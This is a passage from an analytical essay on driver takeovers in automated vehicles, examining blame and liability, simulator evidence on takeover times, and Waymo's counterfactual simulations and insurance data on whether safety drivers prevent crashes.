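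In 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors on Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot handed control to the crew. One pilot pulled the nose up when he should have lowered it, and the plane stalled and fell into the sea, killing all 228 people aboard. American news reports focused on the pilots. Airbus had already recognised the problem with the sensors and begun replacing them, but had not yet replaced the ones on this plane.

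Elish adds that regulators treat an aircraft autopilot as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. When a handover goes wrong after that, only the pilot can officially have failed. Regulators would create the same problem if they judged a Level 3 car only by whether it issued its takeover request on time.

Calling someone a "moral crumple zone", Elish's term, assumes that the blame is misplaced, which has to be shown first. A person can be a convenient target for blame and also be at fault. Elish accepts that the operators at Three Mile Island made the accident worse, and the safety driver in Tempe, another of her examples, could have looked at the road. If the term covers everyone who made a mistake while supervising a flawed machine, it is little help in judging how much blame any of them deserve.

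Elish writes about public perceptions of blame, mainly in the United States, rather than legal liability, and she does not think every automated system produces a moral crumple zone. In the 1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses because of a software error, and the press blamed the computer. The technicians could not see the malfunction, and by the time the story became public, months of inquiry had already pointed to the manufacturer. The jury in the *Benavides* case did not put all the blame on the driver either.

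The experiments support part of the idea. When neither driver avoided the pedestrian, the computer that was driving got 68 points of blame if a second computer was monitoring it, but only 57 if a person was. Having a person there does seem to reduce the blame on the machine. Yet the person monitoring it got no more blame than one who was monitoring another person, 73 points against 74. Participants could blame the machine less without blaming the human more because the ratings didn't have to add up to 100. A jury that has to divide fault into percentages must give somebody else whatever it takes off the machine's share.

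The effect may also be small. When both drivers made a mistake, participants in the first two experiments blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine on a 100-point scale. The difference was 11 points in the fourth experiment, which used realistic newspaper articles, and 2.6 in the fifth, which used a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans. Awad and Levine call this a replication. The direction of the effect did replicate, but a 2.6-point difference would be a modest disadvantage for a driver in court.

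The operators at Three Mile Island and the pilots of Flight 447 tried to fix the problem, and people blamed them for what they did. A driver who expected to become a moral crumple zone would therefore have no particular reason to think that grabbing the wheel would help them escape blame.

### What safety drivers expect

There is little direct evidence about what drivers believe about blame and how it affects them. The most useful comes from Chu and colleagues' 2022 interviews with 26 Chinese safety drivers. These drivers had reasons to worry about blame. Chinese law treated them as responsible for the car even while it drove itself, so a violation by the software put penalty points on the driver's own licence. One man said his company paid some compensation but could do nothing about the points. The accident rate was the most important measure of their performance, and eight said their companies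 would punish or even dismiss them for an accident. At one company, experienced drivers took responsibility for crashes by the newcomers they had trained.

These drivers knew that doing nothing was risky, but they did not think taking over was safe either. One said that if he took over and the car crashed, he might share responsibility for causing the crash, but if he didn't take over, he would have failed in his duty. Another pointed out that because drivers instinctively grab the controls just before a crash, it can be hard to tell afterwards whether they helped to cause it. Two-thirds thought their company's way of assigning responsibility was unfair. So it is unclear whether these drivers believed that trying to prevent a crash earns leniency, as the self-protection argument assumes drivers do.

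Chu and colleagues list liability, along with personal safety and traffic laws, among the concerns that led drivers to ignore company guidance in an emergency. But the two drivers they quote in support spoke of sensing danger and feeling safer with the wheel in their hands, and neither mentioned liability.

A rule at some of the companies provides a better test. The company accepted full responsibility for a crash if the car was driving itself and the safety driver had not interfered, so a driver who wanted only to avoid blame would keep their hands off the controls. The drivers said they would take over anyway. One said fear of liability would not make him let an accident happen, though he couldn't speak for his colleagues.

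If the drivers meant what they said, self-protection is not the main reason they take over late, because they would give up protection to act. A simulator experiment would be more convincing than an interview. Researchers could tell one group that it will lose pay for any crash, tell another that it will lose pay only for crashes after a takeover, and count how often each group touches the controls. If fear of blame matters in the last second, the second group should touch them less often.

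Private drivers could easily differ. An owner has no manager reviewing the recordings, but must deal with insurers and perhaps the police, and may have family in the car. A Level 2 driver who knows that taking over doesn't change who is responsible has little to gain from doing so late except a better chance of avoiding the crash.

### Time to think about blame

Before deliberately grabbing the wheel to avoid blame, a driver would have to foresee the crash, imagine the investigation, and compare how action and inaction would look. People in simulator studies by Zhang and colleagues relied on simple rules even when they had three seconds to decide, so a driver with half a second is unlikely to weigh liability carefully.

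Fear of blame could still affect the decision if the driver felt it beforehand. Suppose a driver who worries about blame needs less evidence before braking. In the simple accumulation model of braking, a driver who looks up *T* seconds before a collision decides to brake after *T*(1 − e^(−*k*)) seconds, where *k* is the evidence threshold. The table shows what happens if worry halves the threshold from 0.2 to 0.1.

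| Time left when driver looks up | Decision at threshold 0.2 | Decision at threshold 0.1 | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s | 0.91 s | 0.48 s | 0.43 s |
| 1 s | 0.18 s | 0.10 s | 0.09 s |

The worried driver gains nearly half a second when there is plenty of time and less than a tenth when there is almost none. The halving is invented for illustration, and worry might instead make a driver hesitate. But if worry does speed drivers up in this way, it should affect early takeovers more than last-second ones.

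A driver also makes many choices well before an emergency. A nervous driver may keep a foot over the brake all day, or take over when a cyclist wobbles 50 metres ahead. At that point the driver has time to think about blame and to remember what happened to a colleague. If fear of blame changes drivers' decisions at all, it probably does so mostly before an emergency, by making them take over sooner and more often. That would fit the high share of takeovers that are precautionary, although ordinary caution would produce the same pattern.

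An employer's fear of blame can change a driver's decision even when the driver feels none. A company that worries about lawsuits or damage to its cars tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble, and after a few months they do it from habit. The manager who wrote the rule, perhaps a year earlier, was trying to avoid liability, but a driver interviewed about blame would truthfully say it had never crossed their mind.

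### When fear holds a driver back

Fear of blame can also make a driver less willing to take over, because the person who takes control may be held responsible for what happens next. The rule at some of the Chinese companies gives drivers a reason not to intervene, and in theory so does Britain's immunity for the user-in-charge.

Awad and Levine suggest that people may learn to act in ways that leave the blame with the machine, for instance by not correcting a mistake after the car has overridden them. They compare this with American judges who use statistical risk scores when deciding whether to release someone before trial. Some observers suspect that judges rely on the scores to reduce their own responsibility if the person commits another crime. The comparison is suggestive, but it is based on suspicion rather than measurement, and judges have much longer to think than drivers do.

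In defensive medicine, doctors order tests or procedures mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and many admit this to researchers. Some also avoid risky patients and operations for the same reason. Fear of liability can therefore lead to too much action or too little, depending on which is easier to defend afterwards. An extra scan is usually easy to defend because it rarely does visible harm and leaves a record of thoroughness.

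Defensive medicine, in which doctors choose care partly to avoid blame, is a poor model for a driver who grabs the wheel with half a second left. The swerve can kill someone, the car's log will show who made it, and the driver lacks the hours or days a doctor has to consider the choice. The comparison is reasonable for a safety driver who takes over early whenever the traffic looks awkward, because that has little downside and looks careful.

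If a company wanted its safety drivers to leave the controls alone while the car was already braking as hard as it could, it would have to promise not to punish them for not intervening, and the drivers would have to believe it. One driver whom Chu and colleagues interviewed knew that leaving the controls alone might clear him, but said "there's no guarantee that the company wouldn't hold me accountable".

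## How quickly and how well people take over

A takeover can help only if the driver acts soon enough and then handles the car well. Researchers have often measured both the speed and the quality of takeovers, nearly always with ordinary drivers in simulators. Most of these drivers did not have to watch the road and got a takeover request. The results therefore apply best to users of Level 3 systems, less well to drivers of Level 2 cars, and least to safety drivers.

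### The standard experiment

*Take over!* (Gold, Damböck and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment whose design many later studies follow. Participants sat in a BMW simulator, a complete car body on a moving base, while the simulated car drove itself at 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a motorway. The researchers told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring, and gave them a visual search task that kept their eyes off the road. After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved into the middle lane and revealed a crash blocking the right-hand lane. At the same moment, a tone and a dashboard icon signalled participants to take over. At the car's current speed, the crash was 5 seconds away for half the participants and 7 seconds away for the other half. They could stop or move into the empty middle lane. A separate group drove the same road manually.

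Takeover time measures only how soon a driver acts, so researchers use several other measures to assess how well the driver takes over. The ones below come from *PADA-AD Test* (Schömig, Wiedemann and colleagues, 2022), which describes a standard simulator test for the German car industry.

| Measure | How researchers obtain it |
|---|---|
| Peak braking | Hardest deceleration between the request and the obstacle |
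| Peak steering | Highest sideways acceleration over the same stretch |
| Smallest time-to-collision | Time left to the obstacle when the car leaves its lane to avoid it (other studies take the lowest value at any point) |
| Lane keeping | How much the car wanders from side to side in the 10 seconds after it passes the obstacle |
| Crashes and near-crashes | Contact with the obstacle or other traffic, or a time-to-collision below 1 second |

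Measures of takeover quality can disagree. A driver who brakes hard may keep a longer time-to-collision, so the same stop can look safe by time-to-collision but rough by deceleration. Crashes are the least ambiguous measure, but a study with 20 or 30 participants usually produces too few of them to compare groups.

### Five seconds or seven

Gold's team excluded four participants who had noticed the crash too early, leaving 15 with the five-second budget and 13 with the seven-second budget. The manual group had 13 drivers with usable data. The last two rows of the table give the average peak acceleration from braking and steering combined.

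| | 5-second budget | 7-second budget |
|---|---|---|
| First braking | 2.06 s | 3.10 s |
| First steering | 2.27 s | 3.65 s |
| Peak acceleration after automated driving | 6.8 m/s² | 5.7 m/s² |
| Peak acceleration in manual driving | 2.9 m/s² | 1.8 m/s² |

Participants with more time waited longer before acting. Liang and colleagues report that the first input came after an average of 2.89 seconds in this group and 2.10 seconds in the group with less time. Drivers therefore used about 0.8 of the two extra seconds before acting and had 1.2 left for the manoeuvre. Those with five seconds braked more often, and two of them swerved onto the hard shoulder although the middle lane was free. In both groups, only a minority looked over their shoulder before changing lanes. This had no consequences because the lane was empty, but a car in the blind spot could have caused collisions in either group.

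Gold and colleagues conclude that people with less time to take over react faster but generally worse. Their evidence that people react worse is thin, since the difference in acceleration (6.8 versus 5.7 m/s²) could easily be due to chance. The difference between automated and manual driving is much clearer. Even with seven seconds, people returning from the search task handled the car more roughly than manual drivers with five. But the manual drivers had been watching the road, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of automation from that of distraction. All the participants worked for BMW, and their average age was about 27.

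### How widely the times vary

Average takeover times hide large differences between people. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, measured routine, unhurried takeovers, as when a car is about to leave a motorway. The 26 drivers, aged 20 to 52, were travelling at a simulated 70 mph (113 km/h). Eureka's *takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety* gives their takeover times as 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. Designers should plan for this range and not just for the average, according to the University of Southampton's *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017).

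A takeover time reflects how much of a hurry the driver was in as well as what the driver could do. The driver who took 25.7 seconds may have been able to act in three. Eriksson, Petermeijer and colleagues report in *Rolling out the red (and green) carpet* that the median takeover takes 2.1 to 3.5 seconds longer without time pressure than with it.

The largest synthesis of this research, *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), covers 129 studies with 4,556 participants. It includes 520 average takeover times, one for each group and condition, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds with a mean of 2.72. The slowest came from a study that gave drivers a 60-second countdown. In one of the fastest, people only had to brake for a red stop sign, which took 0.87 seconds.

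Comparisons within the same study show best what makes people faster or slower, because everything else stays the same:

| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget rather than a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Holding a phone or tablet | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed rather than alert | +1.19 s |
| Looking at a screen, hands free | +0.29 s |
| Able to anticipate the request | −0.54 s |
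| Takeover request rather than none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover rather than first | −1.00 s |
| Audible request rather than a purely visual one | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, anticipation and audible requests each come from five or fewer studies. Age had no consistent effect, even in studies that compared people in their twenties with people around 70. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues suggest that older drivers may react more slowly but choose to take over sooner, which would again mean that takeover time depends partly on motivation.

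Liang and colleagues reviewed research up to 2025 and found no agreement on a universal takeover time. They counted 23 factors that affect takeover time. Because these factors overlap and every laboratory combines them differently, more experiments of the usual kind are unlikely to produce a single number.

### Why 2.7 seconds is not enough

The average takeover time of 2.72 seconds covers only the period up to the driver's first deliberate input, and the driver still needs time after that to avoid the crash. At 120 km/h, a car braking at 8 m/s² needs a further 69 metres to stop, a distance it would cover in 2.1 seconds at its original speed. A driver who takes 2.7 seconds to react therefore needs a time budget of at least 4.8 seconds to stop.

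Many drivers are also slower than average. In the examples that Liang's team lists, the standard deviation among people in the same condition ranges from 0.8 to 1.8 seconds, and the distribution typically has a long tail of slow responses. If takeover times average 2.72 seconds with a standard deviation of 1 second and follow a log-normal curve, as such data often do, one driver in 20 takes more than 4.6 seconds and one in 100 takes more than 5.8. To stop from 120 km/h, these drivers would need budgets of over 6.7 and 7.9 seconds respectively.

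The average also leaves out people who never responded, because they have no takeover time to record. Most of the studies tested each participant in more than one condition, so many of the times come from people who had already practised. Zhang, de Winter and colleagues say their analysis can't show what time budget is safe, since crashes depend on extreme cases such as a driver who has fallen asleep.

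Nor does a takeover time measured with one budget carry over to another. Eriksson and Stanton's review of 25 earlier studies, as Zhang's team summarises it, gives average times for the four most common budgets:

| Time budget | Average takeover time | Time left to act |
|---|---|---|
| 3 s | 1.14 s | 1.86 s |
| 4 s | 2.05 s | 1.95 s |
| 6 s | 2.69 s | 3.31 s |
| 7 s | 3.04 s | 3.96 s |

People take over faster when they have less time, but not by enough to make up the whole difference. On these figures, an average driver at 120 km/h could stop with a time budget of six or seven seconds. With three or four seconds, the driver could not quite stop but might still have time to swerve. The rows come from different studies, so small differences between them mean little.

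Liang and colleagues compared the budgets that researchers recommended in ten studies with the takeover times and found that the budgets were longer by an average of 6.0 seconds. That seems a sensible order of magnitude for the margin, but the evidence is weakened because the result partly reflects which budgets the researchers chose to test. In eight of the ten studies, the recommended budget was at least as long as the longest one tested.

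A very long time budget can also cause problems, because a driver who gets a request long before any hazard is visible may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang's team proposes that the car predict how long its driver will need in the current traffic and add a margin. This works only if the car detects the hazard early enough to give the driver that much time, which has usually not happened when a crash is seconds away.

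### Faster but rougher

Schömig and colleagues developed a test that gives better evidence of what drivers do less well when they hurry. The car drives at 100 km/h on a three-lane motorway. When the takeover request sounds, a barrier appears across the car's lane. The driver must work out which lanes are free and whether another vehicle is approaching from behind. In some versions, the driver has to cross two lanes. In a third of the trials, no lane change is necessary, so participants don't learn to swerve automatically.

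Twenty people had 8 seconds to take over and another 20 had 5.5 seconds. The second group reacted faster and more strongly, was more likely to brake first, hit the barrier more often, and rated the situations as more dangerous. But they did not look in the mirror any sooner, and they first acted before they could have understood the situation. Hurried takeovers may go wrong partly because drivers can act sooner but don't seem able to speed up their understanding of the traffic as much.

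The comparison is limited because the two groups took part in separate studies and the paper doesn't report the number of collisions. Participants also often braked unnecessarily, probably because braking was the easiest way to switch the system off. A driver who brakes in an emergency may therefore only be trying to take control, without having decided that slowing down is best.

*A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior*, by Li, Xuan and Li (2023), tested even shorter warning times. Forty students and university teachers aged 22 to 37 used a desktop simulator with a gaming steering wheel. Their car was travelling at 88 km/h when a voice said "Danger, take over", 3 or 5 seconds before the car would reach a stationary vehicle lying across its lane. Each person experienced both warning times, in light and in heavy traffic. They pressed a button to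 take control, steered round the obstacle, returned to their lane and switched the automation back on.

| Budget and traffic | Time to press the button | Steering reversals per minute | Brake presses per minute | Manual driving after returning to lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 s, light | 1.10 s | 8.9 | 1.1 | 2.9 s |
| 3 s, light | 0.94 s | 13.8 | 2.2 | 4.4 s |
| 5 s, heavy | 1.03 s | 14.1 | 1.8 | 4.5 s |
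| 3 s, heavy | 0.88 s | 14.6 | 3.1 | 7.2 s |

Drivers given two seconds less to take over reacted only about 0.15 seconds faster. In light traffic, they also made about 50% more steering reversals and braked twice as much. Heavy traffic had a similar effect on steering even when drivers had five seconds, so how smoothly they take over does not depend only on the time available. The largest turn of the wheel did not differ clearly between the conditions.

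The researchers stopped any run that ended in a collision and deleted its data, so the worst takeovers are missing from the table. These were probably more common with three seconds than with five, so the table may understate the harm from a short time budget. The reaction times are also not comparable with those of Gold's participants, because pressing a button is easier than braking or steering.

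None of these experiments gave people as little as one second. People can brake within about 0.9 seconds when they know exactly what to do, so the results suggest that a driver with one second left will use the pedals or steering wheel, but will do so before working out where it is safe to go.

### Late warnings in production cars

Some drivers of Level 2 cars wait for a warning before they act, although the cars are not required to give one. Li, Zhou and colleagues tested two Level 2 production cars on a closed track in Chengdu, China (*Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, 2025). Neither car issued a takeover request in any test. When one drifted towards the edge of its lane on a fast bend, its lane-departure warning came 0.42 to 0.79 seconds before it left the lane.

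The fastest group average in the 129 studies was 0.69 seconds, so hardly any driver who relied on the warning could have acted before the car crossed the line. Crossing the line doesn't always mean crashing. In the test with the shortest warning, the car was drifting sideways at about half a metre per second, and at that rate it would have been only a third of a metre over the line if the driver had taken 1.14 seconds to respond. But the researchers found that lane keeping switched off as soon as the warning sounded, so the car could have gone further. That test was at 120 km/h on a bend with a radius of 250 metres, where a car that runs straight on moves nearly 3 metres outwards in 1.14 seconds. Few people would drive that fast round such a bend, but a system set to hold its speed might.

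At 60 km/h, neither car recognised an overturned vehicle, a traffic cone or a cardboard box. One car twice detected a stationary pedestrian dummy and gave a warning 2.0 to 2.3 seconds before it would have hit the dummy, but did not slow down. At that speed, an attentive driver has about one second after such a warning to respond and still stop. Someone looking at a phone probably needs longer.

The researchers recommend giving drivers at least 4.12 seconds' notice when they have to brake and 1.87 seconds when they have to steer. Neither figure is well founded. The first adds the 2.72-second average to 1.40 seconds, the average time left before a collision when test drivers took over from a car that had failed to detect an obstacle. But the drivers were told to wait until the time-to-collision was down to 2 seconds, so the 1.40 seconds largely reflects that rule. The second adds the same 1.40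 seconds to the 0.47-second warning one of the cars gave before leaving its lane, and that sum doesn't correspond to anything a driver has to do.

Drivers outside a test track can also get no warning at all. The Chengdu team modelled its bends on a crash in October 2022, in which a car on Level 2 assistance left a motorway at 111 km/h without slowing for the exit ramp. The steering assistance switched off 2.4 seconds before impact and the rest of the system 0.65 seconds later, with no warning. The driver braked and steered 1.65 seconds after the steering assistance stopped, which is quicker than most laboratory averages. The car hit the guardrail 0.75 seconds later at 87 km/h.

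### Watching the hazard and still crashing

Some drivers fail to take over in time even when they are watching the road. In *Automation Expectation Mismatch*, Victor and colleagues (2018) report three test-track experiments in which 106 people supervised a car that drove itself very reliably. After 30 minutes, the vehicle ahead moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, and some drivers also got explicit instructions about what the system could not do. Even so, 21 of 76 drivers (28%) crashed into the object while looking at it.

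According to the researchers, these drivers saw the object but expected the car to deal with it, so they did not realise that they had to act. By the time the car's failure was obvious, it was too late. If so, the half-hour of faultless driving influenced them more than the instructions did. The Chinese draft rules for Level 2 systems called for a camera on the driver's eyes and a sensor in the steering wheel. A car with both would have registered all 21 drivers as attentive.

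The share might be lower on a public road. People on a test track may assume that the researchers will keep them safe, and someone who recognises a garbage bag may reasonably decide to drive over it. Still, the explanation fits the results of *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study. Participants generally looked at the hazards about as soon with Level 2 assistance as in manual driving, but with assistance they began their first manoeuvre later and let the time-to-collision fall further. In manual driving, most acted before the hazard became urgent.

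Expectation also complicates the theory that drivers brake once enough visual evidence has built up. If trust in the car works like evidence against braking, a supervisor should act later than a manual driver who sees the same obstacle, and a supervisor who trusts the car greatly may not act before impact.

### How far this applies to safety drivers

Safety drivers should take over faster than the typical participant. They are supposed to have their eyes on the road and nothing in their hands, and they have plenty of practice at taking over. All three were associated with shorter takeover times in the meta-analysis.

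The best figure for professional drivers' reaction times comes from manufacturers' records of 1,143 takeovers in real cars, which Favarò and colleagues analysed in 2019. According to a review by Liang and colleagues, the overall average was 1.14 seconds, well under half the laboratory figure, and the manufacturers' averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Liang and colleagues don't say who was driving, but they were very probably safety drivers, because almost nobody else had a car that issued takeover requests at the time. The differences between manufacturers may partly reflect different ways of measuring, and most of these takeovers were presumably routine.

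Safety drivers in test cars usually get no request to take over, although the cars sometimes hand over control when they detect a fault in themselves. A Google report from December 2015, which Li, Xuan and Li cite, lists 272 such cases. In experiments that tested people both with and without a request, those without one took 0.58 seconds longer on average. But across different experiments, groups without a request were slightly faster, at 2.40 seconds against 2.75. Most of the groups without a request were using Level 2 systems and had to watch the road, which may have made up for the missing signal.

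None of these times includes how long a driver takes to decide, unprompted, that the car has made a mistake. The Chengdu tests give a rough idea of how long the rest of a takeover takes, because the drivers didn't have to make that decision. They followed a rule to take over when the time-to-collision reached two seconds. Both drivers were experienced and knew the procedure, and they needed about 0.6 seconds on average to take over after that point.

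It is harder to say whether a safety driver would be among the 28% who watch and don't act. Safety drivers know that their car is unfinished, and most of the Chinese safety drivers whom Chu and colleagues interviewed said they would rather take over even when the car might be right. That attitude should protect them. But a driver whose test car has handled the same junction correctly 200 times has much more reason to trust it than someone who has spent half an hour with a car on a test track, and overtrust should get worse as the software improves. Trainers can tell drivers to expect a failure, but Victor and colleagues also told their participants to expect one, and some still didn't act.

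In the last second, a professional's faster reaction could determine whether taking over slows the car at all before impact. Suppose a car travelling at 72 km/h is one second away from a stationary obstacle. A driver who is braking fully after 0.6 seconds hits the obstacle at about 59 km/h, by which point the car has lost nearly a third of its kinetic energy. A driver who takes 1.14 seconds, the average in the manufacturers' records, hits it at the original 72 km/h.

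## Whether takeovers prevent crashes

A takeover helps if the outcome is better than it would have been had the person left the controls alone. The comparison has to start at the moment of the takeover and keep everything else the same, including the car's speed, its software and the traffic around it.

| If the car drives on | If the person takes over | Effect of the takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Crash | No crash | Prevents the crash |
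| Crash | Milder crash | Mitigates the crash |
| Crash | Equally bad crash | None |
| Crash | Worse crash | Aggravates the crash |
| No crash | No crash | None |
| No crash | Crash | Causes the crash |

Only one of the outcomes in the first two columns happens in any given case, so the outcome alone doesn't show whether the takeover helped. A driver who takes over and hits a wall at 40 km/h has done well if the car would have hit it at 70 km/h. Taking over and stopping safely achieves nothing if the car was about to stop anyway.

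Whether a takeover helped depends on what the car would have done without it. Someone who looks up from a phone a second before impact and brakes has helped if the car would have driven on, even though they should have acted much earlier.

Crash rates alone can't show whether takeovers prevent crashes, because people take over when they see danger. Suppose drivers take over in 100 situations where the car would otherwise have crashed 50 times, and the takeovers reduce that to 25. Suppose also that in 10,000 calm situations nobody takes over and the car crashes ten times. The crash rate is then 25% with a takeover and 0.1% without one, even though the takeovers prevented 25 crashes.

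Crash reports also leave out takeovers that prevented a crash. Chen and Shladover (2024), in *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems*, examined 145 crashes of automated test cars with safety drivers in San Francisco between December 2019 and November 2022. In 26 of them, the automation disengaged right before the crash. Chen and Shladover point out that if a safety driver took over and avoided a crash, there would be no crash report. These 26 cases therefore can't show how often takeovers succeed.

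### How Waymo simulates the missing outcome

Waymo estimates what would have happened without the takeover by counterfactual simulation. The method that Schwall and colleagues describe has four steps:

1. Engineers take the driving software that the car was running at the time and give it the car's position, orientation, speed and acceleration just before the disengagement, along with the recorded sensor data. The software then drives a simulated car for the next few seconds.
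2. They check whether the simulated car ever overlaps with another road user, assuming for now that everyone else moves exactly as they did in reality.
3. If there is an overlap, they replace the other road user's recorded movement with a model of how a person would have reacted to the simulated car. After a response time, the modelled person brakes or swerves within human limits.
4. If the two still touch, the engineers estimate the likelihood of injury from what the car hit, the impact speed and the angle.

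The third step is necessary because other road users were reacting to what the human driver did. In the earlier example, an operator resumes speed because a pedestrian isn't going to cross. The simulated car keeps slowing while the recorded car behind it doesn't, so the two overlap. The driver behind would probably have noticed and slowed too. Waymo has separate models for heavy trucks, pedestrians and cyclists, among others, and calibrated them with data on real collisions and near-collisions.

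The replay also has to use the original software. Waymo's engineers studied these same disengagements to improve later versions, so a newer version would make the car look safer than it was.

### The Phoenix data

Schwall and colleagues applied the method to Waymo's cars in the suburbs of Phoenix, Arizona. The cars drove 6.1 million miles with an operator in 2019, and 65,000 miles with nobody at the wheel between January 2019 and September 2020. The results describe software that is now about seven years old and include every kind of contact, even a pedestrian walking into a stationary car.

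More than 99.9% of disengagements led to no contact in simulation. Schwall and colleagues list 29 simulated contacts and 18 actual ones. Waymo later said that the presence of a human had prevented 62% of crashes, which matches 29 of the 47 total contacts.

Both percentages can be true because they are shares of different totals. If 29 contacts came from fewer than 0.1% of disengagements, operators must have disengaged more than 29,000 times, or at least once every 210 miles on average. Almost none of those takeovers were needed to avoid a contact, but the few that were needed prevented more than half of the contacts the cars would otherwise have had.

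As a measure of prevention, 62% is slightly too high, because two of the contacts in the simulated group actually happened, after the operator had disengaged. Schwall and colleagues moved them there because, in simulation, both would have been moderately worse if the operator had done nothing. Counting these two as actual contacts brings the actual total to 20 and leaves 27 prevented contacts out of 47, or 57%.

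"Crash" also overstates some of these events. Schwall and colleagues expected no injury in 16 of the 29 simulated contacts, and in one of those the cars would have met at under 2 km/h. However, the operators seem to have helped more with the serious cases, since 13 of the 17 contacts with at least a 10% chance of injury were simulated.

How much the operators helped depended heavily on the type of collision:

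| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, as at a junction | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Other | 2 | 4 |

Safety drivers can often see a vehicle that is about to cross their path, but they can do little to avoid being rear-ended at a red light. In four of the cases, the Waymo car was slowing to turn right, with its turn signal on, when another driver tried to pass it on the right. In simulation, the car made the turn each time and collided with the other vehicle. The real operators disengaged the automation, presumably because they saw what the other driver was doing.

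Song and colleagues, cited by Chen and Shladover, concluded that 68% of disengagements came in situations that would otherwise have led to an imminent collision. This result probably differs from the 99.9% figure because the samples were different. Song and colleagues were studying the events that lead up to crashes, so their sample probably consists of disengagements in crash reports, while Waymo counted every disengagement, including routine ones.

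The Phoenix results also provide little evidence about private drivers, because Waymo chose operators with good driving records, trained them, restricted their phone use and monitored them for drowsiness. Schwall and colleagues warn against treating the operators' performance as a guide to that of drivers in general.

### How far to trust the simulations

Waymo simulated its own cars with proprietary models, so outsiders can't easily repeat the work. The company probably had more to gain from simulating too few contacts than too many, because each one is a collision that its software would have had without a takeover. If that influenced the results, the operators prevented more collisions than the figures show.

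A bigger problem is that the models give only one response per situation. If the modelled driver brakes just in time, the event counts as no contact, although a real driver who was glancing at the radio might have hit the car. If the risk left out this way averaged one in a thousand, the 29,000 or more disengagements would have led to about 29 more contacts, twice as many as the simulations found.

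A simulation can also show a collision that would not have happened. In one, the Waymo car meets a driver coming the wrong way at night, brakes fully and stops in its lane, where the other car hits it at about 47 km/h. Schwall and colleagues assumed that the other driver was badly impaired or tired and would have carried straight on. If that driver had swerved, there might have been no collision to prevent.

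The method applies modelled reactions only after an overlap, so it can remove false contacts but doesn't check for missed ones. Suppose another driver waited at a junction only because the operator had sped up. In the simulation, the Waymo car arrives more slowly, but the other driver still waits, as in the recording. If the operator hadn't sped up, that driver might have pulled out in front of the Waymo car.

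Waymo's later driving without operators provides a check on the simulations, which imply that the supervised cars would have had 46 contacts in 6.1 million miles without their operators, or about 7.5 per million miles. *Interpreting Safety Outcomes* (Favaro, Victor and colleagues, 2023) reports that Waymo had 20 contacts in its first million driverless miles. Most of those miles were also in Phoenix, judging by the mileage figures in *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026). The comparison is crude because the software was newer and the streets may have been busier, but it suggests that the simulations predicted too few contacts.

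The paper has no category for collisions that a takeover caused. If an operator took over and hit something that the simulated car would have missed, the collision might be listed among the actual contacts with no indication of its cause, or it might be left out if Waymo considered the car to be under manual control by then. The paper doesn't give a rule for such cases, although they do occur. In 2018, a Waymo test driver in Mountain View, California, took over and hit a motorcyclist.

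None of the 18 actual contacts in Phoenix looks like a collision of this kind. In 14 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind, mostly while it was stopped or slowing gradually. In the other four, somebody changed lanes into it, reversed into it, ran a red light, or walked or rode into it while it was stationary. The operators therefore probably caused few contacts or none, unless Waymo left such events out. But the 57% measures only the contacts they prevented, so finding the net benefit would require subtracting any they caused.

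### Supervised and driverless miles

Insurance claims offer a way round this problem. In *Comparative Safety Performance of Autonomous- and Human Drivers*, a joint study by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re, Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2023) counted a collision as supervised automated driving if the automation was on at any time in the five seconds before impact. That includes collisions the safety driver's own manoeuvre may have caused. The table shows claims for damage to other people's property that Waymo's insurance paid or would probably have to pay.

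| Who was driving | Miles (millions) | Claims per million miles | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo's trained drivers, manually | 14.4 | 2.22 | 1.52–3.13 |
| Automation with a safety driver | 35.2 | 0.17 | 0.06–0.37 |
| Automation alone | 3.9 | 0.78 | 0.16–2.27 |

For insured private drivers in the same areas, the rate was a little over 3. The automated cars with safety drivers did better than the trained drivers or the software alone, as one would expect if the driver and the software each caught some of the other's mistakes. But the difference between 0.17 with safety drivers and 0.78 without them is based on only nine claims, six with and three without. Even if safety drivers made no difference, there would be about a one in twenty chance that three or more of the nine claims would fall in the driverless miles.

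The two sets of miles differ in other ways too. According to *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo removes the human only after judging the car ready to drive alone in the conditions concerned. The driverless miles should therefore have come from more mature software, which makes the lower rate with a safety driver more impressive. But testing may have included easier routes.

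In the 2023 study, driverless cars had 76% fewer property claims per mile than private drivers, and supervised cars had 95% fewer. Di Lillo's group later studied 25.3 million driverless miles and found 88% fewer, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Either the software had improved or bad luck had raised the first driverless claim rate. Either way, a safety driver would have had fewer claims to prevent than the 2023 comparison suggested.

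With weaker software, a safety driver probably matters more. Chen and Shladover calculated these crash rates for San Francisco:

| Cars | Crashes per million miles |
|---|---|
| Uber, driven by people | 15.5 |
| Automated with a safety driver, four companies | 15.7 |
| Waymo, driverless | 14.1 |
| Cruise, driverless | 59 to 64 |

Cruise, owned by General Motors, stopped driverless operation in October 2023. If its supervised cars had crashed about as often as the average supervised car, its safety drivers would have been preventing roughly three-quarters of its crashes. However, the average for supervised cars combines four companies, and Cruise's own rate may have been higher. The driverless crash counts also come partly from a federal database that included very minor contacts, and the driverless samples were small.

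### Private drivers on real roads

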